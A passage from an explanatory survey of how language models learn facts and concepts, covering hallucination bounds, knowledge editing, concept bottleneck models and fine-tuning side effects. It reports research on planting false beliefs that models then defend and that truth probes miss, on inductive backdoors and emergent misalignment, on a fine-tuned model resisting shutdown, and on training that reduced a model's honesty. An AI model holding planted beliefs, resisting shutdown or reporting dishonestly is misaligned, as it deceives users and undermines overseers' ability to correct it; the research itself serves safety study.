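The minimum is therefore about 18 per cent, close to the 20 per cent in the simple version. With one million statements it would be about 8 per cent, and with 10,000 the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no minimum. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate as low as about s, so the estimate is nearly exact when N is large.

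The 20 per cent is a share of statements, not of people. Suppose that out of 1,000 statements, 200 are about people who appear once and 800 are about 80 people who appear ten times each. Then 200 of the 280 people, or 71 per cent, appear once, but s is still 20 per cent.

The proof assumes that the correct answers are random, so nothing else about a person helps predict their birthday. It also assumes that each question has one correct answer, that the training data contain no errors, and that users ask about people as often as the corpus mentions them. Finally, it requires the model to be calibrated, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors but would model the text poorly. Kalai and colleagues say that such errors are inevitable only for base models.

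Fine-tuning could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks a fact, but common tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for that answer, so even a wild guess has a better expected score. They suggest telling models that, for example, a mistake loses nine points and a correct answer earns one. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90 per cent confident.

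*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier version of the bound. *Innovation* (2026) argues that that paper's main result becomes empty once the corpus is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about how regularly probability is spread over the facts. The 2025 version avoids this problem because its correction shrinks as the corpus grows, but it relies on the strong assumption that answers are random. *Innovation* also distinguishes the claim that a calibrated model must make some errors from the stronger claim that it must make them at about the rate of unseen facts.

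For a developer, the bound's main limitation is that it covers only facts missing from the corpus. BLOOM failed on about three-quarters of the questions that had around ten relevant documents, so real error rates can be far above the minimum. The 2023 paper argued that models have no statistical need to invent article titles, because these usually appear more than once, but chatbots in 2025 still invented a dissertation title.

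### New facts in unrelated answers

Learning one fact can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models on a short invented text that associates joy with the color vermilion (*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, 2025). Afterwards, a model completed "The color of polluted water is" by saying that it is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion.

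They repeated this with 1,320 texts, training on each one separately. The texts contained one of twelve keywords for colors, places, jobs or foods, and ranged from true statements to scrambled words. To measure how far a keyword spread, the researchers used prompts on the same theme and computed

spread = average of (probability of the keyword after training / probability before).

For example, if the probability of "vermilion" as the color of sand rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, that prompt would contribute a value of 100.

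The best predictor was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in its text before training. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 tended to spread, while more probable ones spread very little. This pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. It also held among texts that shared a keyword, so it can't be just because some words are rarer than others. Three exposures to a text were enough for the pattern to appear, even with 20 training steps between them.

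An experiment supports the idea that surprise causes the spreading. Sun and colleagues rewrote the 48 texts that had spread most so that they introduced the surprising idea in smaller steps, which made the keyword more probable. The spread fell by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and 50 per cent in the other two models, and the models still learned the original text. Discarding the largest 8 per cent of weight changes reduced the spread in PaLM 2 by a median of 96 per cent.

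The researchers don't know why the spreading occurs or why the second remedy works. In PaLM 2, the spread grew along with memorisation of the text, but in Llama and Gemma it did not. Most of their experiments added one text at a time, so they offer limited evidence about what happens when thousands of new facts interact. For a single text, though, a developer can estimate the spread before training by calculating the keyword's probability, which makes it one of the few predictable side effects.

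### Inserting a fact on purpose

A developer can try to add a chosen fact to a model instead of predicting which facts it will pick up. This is called knowledge editing. One method changes selected weights directly so that a phrase such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to "450F" instead of "350F". Knowledge editing is difficult because a fact has implications beyond the edited phrase. A model that had really learned the new temperature would also set a smart oven differently and might expect bakeries to replace their ovens more often.

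In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether inserted facts have such consequences. They inserted 24 false claims, one at a time, into Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. They compared three methods: a persuasive prompt, direct weight editing with a leading technique called AlphaEdit, and training on synthetic documents. For the third, another model wrote 40,000 varied texts, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and marked the start of each synthetic document, because otherwise the model mentioned the claim in unrelated answers.

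They then set practical tasks, asked about consequences without mentioning the claim, and asked for rough estimates that would depend on it. Weight editing did poorly throughout, often changing one aspect or consequence of the claim without changing the rest. This may be partly because AlphaEdit accepts only single statements, so the researchers had to break their detailed stories into pieces. Synthetic documents and prompts both produced answers consistent with the claim, except when it was blatantly false. Variety among the documents was important, as it had been with the invented biographies.

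Slocum and colleagues told the models that they might have learned something false, asked them to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, but those trained on documents usually defended it. In a test of a different model, Qwen3-32B, on six claims, reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens made no consistent difference. A language model graded the answers, and the researchers left out the ambiguous ones, so the models may have been less consistent than these results suggest.

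A standard probe for truth missed this difference. Slocum and colleagues trained it on ordinary true and false statements, and it classified most of the inserted claims as true whether they came from documents or just from a prompt. They then built a stricter probe, which also learned from examples of inserted claims, and tested it on topics it had not seen. For claims inserted through documents, its success depended on how plausible they were:

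| Type of false claim | Example | Could the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Earlier event | A golfer turned down a move to a rival league in 2022 | Not in three of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

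Detecting an inserted claim with a probe does not prove that the model treats the claim as false. The synthetic documents used more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference. But the models' behaviour also varied with the plausibility of the claim. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. Physics problems alone would have suggested that the insertion had worked.

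*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to make inserted facts easier to switch on and off. It trains a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, with the fact listed under a special tag in the prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the models abandoned the inserted facts more easily in long arguments than did 25 comparison models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

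These results and the work on spreading suggest that surprising claims are the hardest to control. Such claims may appear in answers where they are irrelevant, yet still not hold up when the model is questioned. However, the two groups of researchers used different models and measured different things. Training on narrow data can also have a separate side effect, which is to change a model's character.

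### One fact or a whole class

Forecasts are much more accurate for a class of facts than for a single one. Using Kandpal and colleagues' results, someone who knew how many documents matched each question could have estimated BLOOM's average score on a similar set of questions quite well. But BLOOM missed up to 45 per cent of the questions with around 10,000 matching documents and correctly answered a quarter of those with around ten, so the document count was not a reliable way to predict whether it would know a particular answer.

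Extreme cases are easier to predict. A large model will almost certainly learn Einstein's birthday, and it cannot learn the birthday of someone who is not in its corpus. For facts in between, a forecaster would need to know how often and in what forms they appear in the corpus, and how the model divides its capacity. Outsiders usually lack even the information about the corpus. Kandpal and colleagues could only estimate the document counts for GPT-3 because OpenAI had not released its training data.

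A developer can make a model much more likely to learn a particular fact by including many varied documents that state it in both directions. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, this worked well for plausible claims but less reliably for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. The developer would still have to test the model with questions about the fact's consequences, because a model can repeat a sentence perfectly without being able to use the information in it.

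## Do named concepts keep their meaning inside a model?

A concept such as "tail" or "beard" is harder to test than a fact, because a model can match the word to the right pictures most of the time for reasons that have little to do with tails or beards. Much of the research on this problem uses pictures, since people can see whether a tail is there, and much of it relies on one family of models, CLIP.

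### How CLIP scores a concept

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, consists of two networks that learn together from pictures and their captions. One turns a picture into a vector, and the other turns a piece of text into a vector of the same size. Training pulls the vectors of a picture and its own caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. Every vector has length one, so the product of the two is a similarity between −1 and 1:

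score = picture vector · phrase vector.

For example, a picture with the vector (0.8, 0.6) has a score of 0.96 for a phrase at (0.6, 0.8) and 0 for a phrase at (0.6, −0.8). Anyone can therefore type "a tail" and get a tail score for a million pictures without labelling any of them.

A high score means that the phrase and the picture go together, but the thing named may not be visible. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, scored pictures of cats, dogs and cars for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail", and found that the three scores rose and fell together. "Tail" was active even on pictures that showed only a cat's face. Fine distinctions can also disappear. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that its method may represent "white undertail covert" and "white undertail feather" almost identically, although the difference could distinguish two bird species.

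Part of the trouble may lie in CLIP's design. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no model which compares pictures and text in this way can both name the objects in a picture and keep track of which object has which property. Suppose a picture contains a cube and a ball. Its vector should lie close to those for "cube" and "ball" and far from those for all other objects, and the best place for it is along the sum of the two. In a simplified version of the argument, colours add up in the same way. A red cube next to a blue ball then gives

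cube + red + ball + blue,

and a blue cube next to a red ball gives the same sum in a different order. Both pictures get the same vector, so no phrase can score higher for one than for the other. Kang and colleagues make the same claim about spatial relations and negation. They mention search engines built on CLIP that return yellow coats to someone who asked for "not a yellow coat".

The proof assumes that each picture sits at the best possible point for naming its objects. A model could presumably keep the two pictures slightly apart by naming objects a little less accurately, so the proof is more convincing as an explanation of why CLIP does poorly on such cases than as evidence that every CLIP-like model must fail on them. To address the problem, Kang and colleagues keep a similarity score for each pair of word and picture patch, and train a small network to read the resulting grid. This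 did better than CLIP on a range of tests.

### Four kinds of wrong match

*From What to How* traces CLIP's wrong scores to particular internal features. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders with 30,000 features on the last layer of several versions of CLIP. For each picture and phrase, they then estimated how much the score would fall if they switched a feature off:

contribution ≈ activity of the feature × change in score per unit of activity.

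For each ImageNet category, they recorded how much each feature usually contributes to the category's score when a picture belongs to it. Then they looked for pictures from other categories that also scored high, and flagged any feature whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its usual level. After reviewing the flagged features by hand, they counted 232 failures of four kinds. These came from ambiguous words such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine, compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", writing in the picture, and misleading visual cues.

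They also tested whether better phrasing helps. The last two columns below show the change in the probability that a true picture scores higher than a misleading one.

| Kind of failure | Cases | Longer description | Longer description in phrases such as "an image of a …" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous word | 76 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound noun | 78 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
| Writing in the picture | 21 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
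| Misleading visual cue | 57 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

A longer description can make clear which kind of crane the user wants, but rewording had no effect on visual cues. Larger versions of CLIP did better on these problems but didn't solve them. One weakness of the method is that the researchers named the features using another CLIP model, which may confuse the same things.

A feature's role can change while the feature stays the same, as a medical example shows. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell melanomas from other lesions, using the vectors of WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for pictures of skin. The classifier relied heavily on features that respond to a red or pink tint in the background, which counted against a diagnosis of melanoma. Adding red to the test pictures cut its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent and raised it on other lesions from 68.1 to 82.8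 per cent.

They then retrained the classifier while adding random amounts of "red" to the vectors. Extra red in the pictures now reduced its performance on melanomas by about 5 points instead of 21. One of the red features also changed from evidence against melanoma to evidence for it, which makes medical sense only if the feature responds to redness in the lesion itself. The label "red" would have been roughly right for that feature before and after retraining, but it would not have shown how the feature affected the diagnosis.

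### Models that must decide through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is an attempt to settle in advance what the parts of a model stand for. It first gives a picture a score for each concept on a fixed list, and then makes its decision from those scores alone, usually as a weighted sum:

score for a species = w₁ × (curved beak) + w₂ × (red wing) + …

If the model misidentifies a bird, a person can see which concepts led to the mistake. They can also override a concept's score, for instance by setting "red wing" to zero, and the decision changes accordingly. Both uses depend on the "red wing" score reflecting whether the bird has red wings.

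Originally, people labelled every concept in every training picture. Labelling 4,800 bird photographs for 112 concepts takes more than half a million judgements, and most applications have no such labels. Builders have therefore turned to vision-language models, which are trained on a huge range of pictures and text. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists three ways to get labels from them: measuring the similarity between the picture and the concept's name, as CLIP does; running an object detector that accepts any phrase; and asking a yes-or-no question of a model that answers in words.

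Some builders also let a language model write the list of concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of concepts produced this way for birds. They include "loud, rasping voice", which no photograph can show, and "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse", which do not describe birds.

### Do the labels match human ones?

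To test the labels themselves, Debole and colleagues gave every model the same list of concepts and compared the results with human labels, or with the known settings for computer-drawn pictures. They used three collections:

| Collection | Pictures | Concepts | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | computer-drawn objects in coloured surroundings | 42, such as "blue wall" | Is the object a red pill? |
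| CelebA | faces of celebrities | 39, such as "eyeglasses" | Male or female? |
| CUB | birds | 112, such as "striped wing" | Which of 200 species? |

They compared three labellers: CLIP, an object detector called Grounding DINO, and a small version of LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures. Precision is the share of a labeller's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct "yes" labels it finds. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

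| Labeller | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The labels were worst for the simplest pictures. All three labellers' training data must have included many red things and cubes, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the pictures' artificial look caused the errors. If so, a model can recognise a concept well in photographs but not in another style of picture.

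LLaVA's prompt began by stating the picture's class, such as the species of the bird, which a labeller would not normally have. It could therefore have answered some questions from general knowledge about the species, without using the picture.

Debole and colleagues then trained five concept bottleneck models. One learned from the human or known labels and one from LLaVA's answers. Two existing designs, LaBo and LF-CBM, used CLIP scores, and a third, VLG-CBM, used Grounding DINO's labels. The first number in each cell of the table below measures how well the model did the task, where 1 is perfect. The second is the average probability that a concept scores higher for a picture that has it than for one that lacks it.

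| Model | Source of labels | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | people or known settings | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Naïve | LLaVA | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| LF-CBM | CLIP | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

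Guessing would normally give a concept score of 0.5, so averages of 0.2 or 0.3 are strange, and the comparison between models is safer to rely on than the scores. That comparison shows that a model's task performance is a poor guide to the quality of its concepts. Among the four models with machine-made labels, LF-CBM did best on the task in all three collections, so a developer choosing by task score would always pick it. On birds, its concept scores were as bad as any in the table, while VLG-CBM had much better concept scores and did only slightly worse on the task.

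In the bird task, every model except LaBo started from a network that had already learned to recognise these species, and only LaBo did badly. A likely explanation is that the other models' concept scores carried species information the network had already learned, whatever the scores were named.

### Leakage

Leakage is information in a concept's score that doesn't belong to the concept. Debole and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a basketball team's name on a shirt and records it in the score for "young", because the name helps predict that the person is male.

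Leakage can occur even when every concept looks accurate. Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels using three concepts: "standing", "brown coat" and "hump". All the animals are standing, half of each kind are brown, and only the camels have humps. The model gives "standing" a score of 0.9 for every camel and 0.7 for every cow. These scores are all correct when rounded to yes or no, but a classifier that uses only the "standing" score can separate the animals perfectly by drawing a line at 0.8.

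The explanation would give standing as the reason the animal is a camel. If a reader then tried to help by raising the score for a standing cow from 0.7 to 1, the model would call the cow a camel.

Debole and colleagues' test for leakage starts by sorting the concepts from least to most related to the answer. They then train one simple classifier on the true labels of the first concept and another on the model's scores for it, and compare how well the two classifiers do the task. They repeat this with the first two concepts, the first three and so on. The leakage is

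leakage = (average advantage of the model's scores) / (1 − average result with true labels),

where any negative advantage counts as zero. They use a score called F1, but plain accuracy works for the example:

| Concepts available | True labels | Model's scores | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Standing, brown coat | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Standing, brown coat, hump | 1 | 1 | 0 |

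The average advantage is 0.33 and the average result with true labels is 0.67, so the leakage is 0.33/0.33 = 1, the highest possible value.

On the faces, the leakage score was 0.99 for the model with LLaVA's labels and 0.92 for VLG-CBM. The standard model, which used human labels, also leaked, scoring 0.41, and "big lips" and "bald" apparently leaked the most. On shapes, the two models that used CLIP scores had leakage scores of 0.81 and 0.64.

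All four models with machine-made labels scored 0.02 or less on birds, but this doesn't mean that their concepts were sound. The test measures only what the concept scores reveal about the species beyond what the true labels already reveal. In the usual version of the bird collection, every species has its own combination of labels, so the true labels are enough to identify the species and there is little left to leak.

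A score can also mix several concepts. To measure this, Debole and colleagues trained a second model to predict the true concepts from the learned scores, and noted how useful each score was for each concept. A score gets 1 for disentanglement if it helps predict only one concept, and 0 if it is equally useful for all of them. With four concepts, a score equally useful for two and useless for the others gets 0.5. The standard model had the highest average in every collection, between 0.74 and 0.99. The other models' averages ranged from 0.18 to 0.60. In the model that learned the faces from LLaVA's labels, "goatee" and "wearing lipstick" were among the most mixed scores.

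Real traits are also correlated, so some mixing could reflect the faces in the collection. But the standard model's learned scores again came closest to the correlations among the true concepts.

### Newer labellers

LLaVA-Phi3 was small even for 2025. Debole and colleagues mention that larger models might label better, but they didn't test any because of the cost. There is some evidence about larger labellers, but none of it repeats their comparison. In *CURE* (2025), people judged concept labels that GPT-4o had given to online reviews. They rated all of the labels for Yelp reviews and 70 per cent of those for film reviews as good, but they judged only ten labels from each source, and the labels were for text instead of pictures.

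*PriCBMs* (2026), a study of concept bottlenecks that detect private information in pictures, used three much newer models as judges. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave its concepts average quality ratings of 3.61, 4.03 and 3.50, and overall they rated its concepts higher than LaBo's. But models may make the same mistakes as each other, so their favorable ratings are weaker evidence than agreement with people who have looked at the pictures.

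Another option is to limit human labelling. Debole and colleagues suggest asking people to label only the concepts that machines label badly, and *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) aims to refine machine-labelled models with minimal human annotation.

### What the bird labels measure

The bird collection, which is the standard test for these models, has a problem that better labellers would not solve. According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026), a single worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled each picture, although papers often describe the labels as the work of experts. The version with 112 concepts then uses a majority vote to give every picture of a species the same labels, so a photograph that shows only a bird's head still gets the usual leg colour for its species.

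The species labels agree with the labels for individual pictures in only about 82 per cent of cases. Counting only the labels that the workers were sure of raises this to 84 per cent. A model that reported exactly what the workers saw in each picture would therefore be about 82 per cent accurate when scored against the species labels. To do much better, a model would have to recognise the species and fill in the traits that such birds usually have, as a model that recognises a dog can answer "four legs" without counting.

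This makes Grounding DINO's results on birds less impressive. Its precision and recall can't be compared directly with the 82 per cent, but a labeller that checked only for visible traits probably wouldn't have matched the species labels so closely.

Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the workers' concept labels alone, without the pictures, and the best one named the correct species 37.5 per cent of the time. Reported accuracies for widely used concept bottleneck models exceed 70 per cent. The workers made mistakes, and yes-or-no labels leave out gradations that a picture contains, so 37.5 per cent is not a strict limit. Still, the gap is large enough to raise the question of where the rest of the accuracy comes from.

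The concept embedding model, a popular design, stores both a score and a vector for each concept. Saralajew and colleagues could not reconstruct its decisions from the scores alone, because the missing information was in the vectors. A user who inspects the scores therefore sees only part of what the model uses.

Scores can also carry information about the species, because in most of these models the score for "curved beak" can depend on the whole picture. When Saralajew and colleagues built versions in which each score depends on one small patch, the accuracy with which a classifier could identify species from the scores fell from 72 to 43 per cent, close to what it could achieve from the true concepts.

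But limiting the view did not make the scores depend on the right part of the bird. When the researchers trained these versions on the species labels, scores for the body, wings and tail often responded to the head. In the concept embedding model, covering the relevant part of the bird hardly changed the concept's score.

This also affects corrections. If the "curved beak" score has been tracking the species rather than the beak, the final layer has learned to use it as evidence of the species. A person who looks at the beak and changes the score then gives that layer a different kind of information from the kind it was trained on.

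Rounding every score to yes or no would stop the leakage in the cow example. It would help less with the birds, because a list of yes-or-no answers can still identify the species. Not all researchers want to remove every leak. Saralajew and colleagues accept that a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need some extra information to work well, provided that developers know where that information comes from and each named score still depends on the concept it names.

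### Giving a concept a fixed place

No short list of concepts covers everything language models write about, so developers cannot copy the bird classifiers' approach. They can try to assign a few concepts to specific parts of the network, or design the network so that its parts are easier to identify. Either way, they need to know whether each part keeps its intended meaning and whether the same information also exists elsewhere in the model.

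An early example of the second approach is the Backpack, a language model that Hewitt (2024) presents in *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*. It gives each word several "sense" vectors and weights them according to the context. Changing a sense vector can directly influence the output, and Hewitt uses this to choose a topic and to reduce gender bias. The design fixes where the senses are in the model, but their meanings are learned during training, so people still have to work them out afterwards.

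Concept bottleneck language models, as Ye and Cui (2026) describe them in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, go further by forcing all computation through an interpretable layer, so that the model can use only features that people have specified. If this works, no information can bypass that layer to affect the output.

For a sentence about dogs, the layer must also carry information about tense, tone and the next word. If it has room only for named concepts, training will tend to push this extra information into their scores, as it pushed species information into "curved beak". If the developer adds unnamed units for the extra information, information about dogs can pass through them too. The results with pictures suggest checking for both problems before trusting the names.

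Ye and Cui tried a less restrictive method on Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion weights whose internal vectors have 3,072 entries. They reserved 16 of these entries for five concepts: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. Each concept got one to four entries, which should switch together to a fixed positive value when the text the model is writing requires the concept, and to zero otherwise.

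For training data, they had other language models write 50,000 texts, each of which required knowledge of a random selection of the five concepts. A text could count as needing "dogs" without containing the word. In the first stage of training, the researchers wrote the correct values into the reserved entries themselves, so that the model could learn to use them. In the second, the model had to produce the values, and they trained it to reduce

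error = prediction error + λ × average of (actual value − correct value)².

The number λ grew over time, which shifted the emphasis towards getting the switches right. This formula doesn't require the model to use the switches, so the model could have set them correctly and continued to rely on its own representation of dogs in the other 3,056 entries.

Ye and Cui tested this by overriding the switches while the model was writing. When they asked for a funny story with "animals" and "dogs" on, the model wrote about a dog called Rover. With "animals" on and "dogs" off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. With "animals", "dogs" and "programming" all on, it wrote about a dog that wanted to learn to code. When they asked for its favourite animal with "animals" off and "food" on, it changed the subject to cooking. The model can clearly use the switches, but Ye and Cui show only a handful of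 completions and give no success rate.

They then trained probes to detect each concept, first in the original model and then in the 3,056 unreserved entries of the new one.

| Concept | Original model, all entries | New model, without the reserved entries |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Animals | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Food | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% |
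| Finance (no switch) | 87.0% | 85.4% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 10.4 points for the five concepts but by only 1.6 for finance, so the model had moved some of the information into the reserved entries. Ye and Cui attribute this to efficiency, since once a concept is always available in one place, a second copy takes up room that the model could use for something else.

Much of the information still survived elsewhere in the model, and a probe could detect programming almost as well as before. The switches still steered the printed examples despite the remaining copies, but a developer who turned "programming" off for safety could not assume that the model had lost access to the concept. Further training or an unusual prompt might lead the model to use those copies again.

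The meaning of each switch is also less certain than its name suggests. The training labels reflect how other language models understood the instruction to write something that requires knowledge of dogs. Ye and Cui report that the switches came on at the right points in their examples, except in the first few layers. However, they did not compare the switches with human judgements or look for shortcuts like those researchers have found in the bird classifiers.

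General performance also fell as more entries were reserved. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 11.04 to 11.16 with 16 reserved entries, to 12.04 with 64 and to 12.22 with 128. The loss was therefore small for five concepts, but it might not be for a vocabulary of hundreds.

Gradient routing also gives information a fixed place, by controlling which weights a piece of training data may change. Normally, every batch of text adjusts every weight. With gradient routing, the developer labels some of the data and blocks its adjustments to weights outside a chosen part of the network. For example, in a network with ten blocks, texts about dogs might be allowed to change only the tenth. If the developer deletes that block after training, what the model learned from those texts should be removed too.

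The labels on the data determine what the tenth block is for, so its meaning is only as reliable as the labels. An unlabelled text about dogs will change all ten blocks, and texts about wolves or pet shops can teach the other nine a good deal about dogs. Ye and Cui's result gives some reason to hope that these nine blocks would learn less about dogs than this suggests, because they gain little from information that the tenth block already supplies. Ye and Cui expect the same effect from any training signal that reliably provides a feature in a fixed place, but their evidence comes from five concepts in one small model. A developer using gradient routing would still need to delete the tenth block and test what information about dogs remains in the rest of the network.

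## Why does fine-tuning teach things the data never say?

Giving a concept a fixed place in a network helps only with concepts the developer thought of in advance. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that nobody was considering, in areas the training data do not mention. These changes are called side effects. The spread of "vermilion" into answers about polluted water was a small example, limited to one word. Larger side effects can alter a model's honesty, politics or willingness to cause harm.

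### From insecure code to business skills

The best-known case is *Emergent Misalignment*, in which Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to open questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of these questions, while the original model never did. In a control experiment, the users said they wanted the flawed code for a computer security class. Training on these examples did not produce the broad change, so the effect depended on the apparent reason for writing the flawed code as well as on the code itself.

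Harmless data can have a similar effect. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to use outdated names from a nineteenth-century book for about 200 birds. The model then answered some unrelated questions as if it were still the nineteenth century. For example, it cited the electric telegraph as a major recent invention.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested fine-tuning data that a business might use. They wrote 200 questions about economics and answered them in dry academic prose, once with a right-wing slant and once with a left-wing one. The answers were factually defensible and passed automatic moderation. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set and had a judge model rate the political lean of its answers on ten other subjects, such as criminal justice and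 the environment. Two more datasets contained practical business advice, and another contained workplace advice that explained individual complaints in terms of systems and policy.

| Training data | Examples | Average shift (positive = left) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.13 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.14 |
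| Workplace advice | 50 | +0.15 |

Graham and colleagues call this ideological generalisation. It also appeared in multiple-choice tests that needed no judge, and it left scores on school mathematics almost unchanged, so an ordinary check of the model's abilities would have missed it. The models trained on right-leaning text preferred the word "right" when asked which way to turn at a fork. On eight open questions such as "What do you think about [group]?", 28 per cent of the right-leaning economics model's answers contained extreme views, compared with none of the original model's.

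Fine-tuning seems to have weakened the right-leaning economics model's general restraint as well as shifting its politics. On prompts designed to draw out hard-left views, its extremity score rose from 0.11 to 0.31, not far below the left-leaning model's 0.37. The shifts were much smaller in Gemma-3, an open model with 12 billion weights, where they averaged −0.04 and +0.09.

The same researchers found a more dangerous change after training a model on 100 accurate answers about food safety, written in the voice of a wellness magazine. When users expressed dangerous delusions, the model's score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58. But its answers to neutral control questions also scored as more credulous, so part of the measured shift may have been a change of style.

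After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a business-skills dataset used to train it turned out to have made the model less honest, according to company documentation cited in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026). The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the training also covered how to deal with adversarial agents, and that Anthropic removed it for the next model.

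Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that next model, Opus 4.8, describes it as markedly more honest when it works on its own, and much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. The company also found it somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, although added safeguards closed the gap in practice. thezvi suspects that removing the training on adversarial agents caused this weakness. The two models may differ in other ways, so comparing them can't show how much of either change came from removing the business data. If thezvi is right, though, the data that taught the unwanted habit also taught the model to resist prompt injection, and removing it weakened that skill.

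### Three explanations

Anthropic researchers have proposed a persona selection model, in which fine-tuning brings out a character that the model already learned in pretraining. A broad corpus contains text by scientists, swindlers and Victorian naturalists, and a model that can tell from a few lines who is writing will predict the next words better. Fine-tuning examples then act as evidence about which character is giving the answers:

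odds after training = odds before × (how much likelier the character makes each example)ⁿ,

where n is the number of independent examples. Suppose the odds that a Victorian is answering, rather than a modern assistant, start at one to a million, and a Victorian is ten times as likely to use each old bird name. After six names the odds are even, and after ten they are 10,000 to one. Training changes weights and doesn't literally calculate odds, but the example shows how a small amount of consistent data could overturn a strong starting assumption.

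A modern assistant that uses old names only for birds would fit the data just as well, so this is another case of underspecification. Graham and colleagues cite earlier work that found the broad change is easier for a network to learn. This agrees with the simplicity calculation for cows and camels, because a character already learned in pretraining needs little further description, but the network would still have to learn an exception for birds. The control experiment with the security class also fits this account, because a teacher's assistant might well write flawed code on request, while someone who slips flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious.

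Graham and colleagues also trained a model on answers about music in the voice of a snobbish classical professor. The model gave right-leaning answers on some subjects and left-leaning ones on the environment. A simple shift to the left or right would not produce this mixture, but taking on a particular character might.

Another explanation treats side effects as ordinary learning from features that occur together, with no need for a hidden character. Each example has a tone, a length and a degree of directness as well as a subject, and training changes weights that many other answers also depend on. Ye and colleagues found a likely case when they tested for resistance to being shut down. The original model often answered questions about shutdown with a disclaimer or a standard refusal. The researchers believe that fine-tuning on ordinary direct answers made the model more willing to engage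 with these questions, and the model then resisted shutdown in some of its new answers.

Tone also mattered in the political experiments. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in the usual style of a chatbot, keeping their content, the shifts became smaller. But a tone can be evidence about a character as well as a feature in its own right, so this result is consistent with both accounts. The telegraph example is too. A telegraph doesn't resemble a bird's name, which favours the character account, but both appear in old books, so a model could have linked them in pretraining without representing an author.

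A third explanation starts from the geometry of the model's internal vectors. Suppose fine-tuning moves these vectors in a direction d, and that movement along another direction v makes the model more flattering. The change in flattery is then roughly

d · v.

If d = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), each unit of the intended change also adds 0.6 units of flattery, whereas if v = (0, 1), it adds none. Two traits could therefore be linked inside a model even though people see no connection between them.

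Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, put this idea to a large test. They took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave, trained four base models on one value at a time, and measured how closely each resulting model followed the others. If a is the original score for a value and a′ the new one, an improvement counts as

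(a′ − a) / (1 − a),

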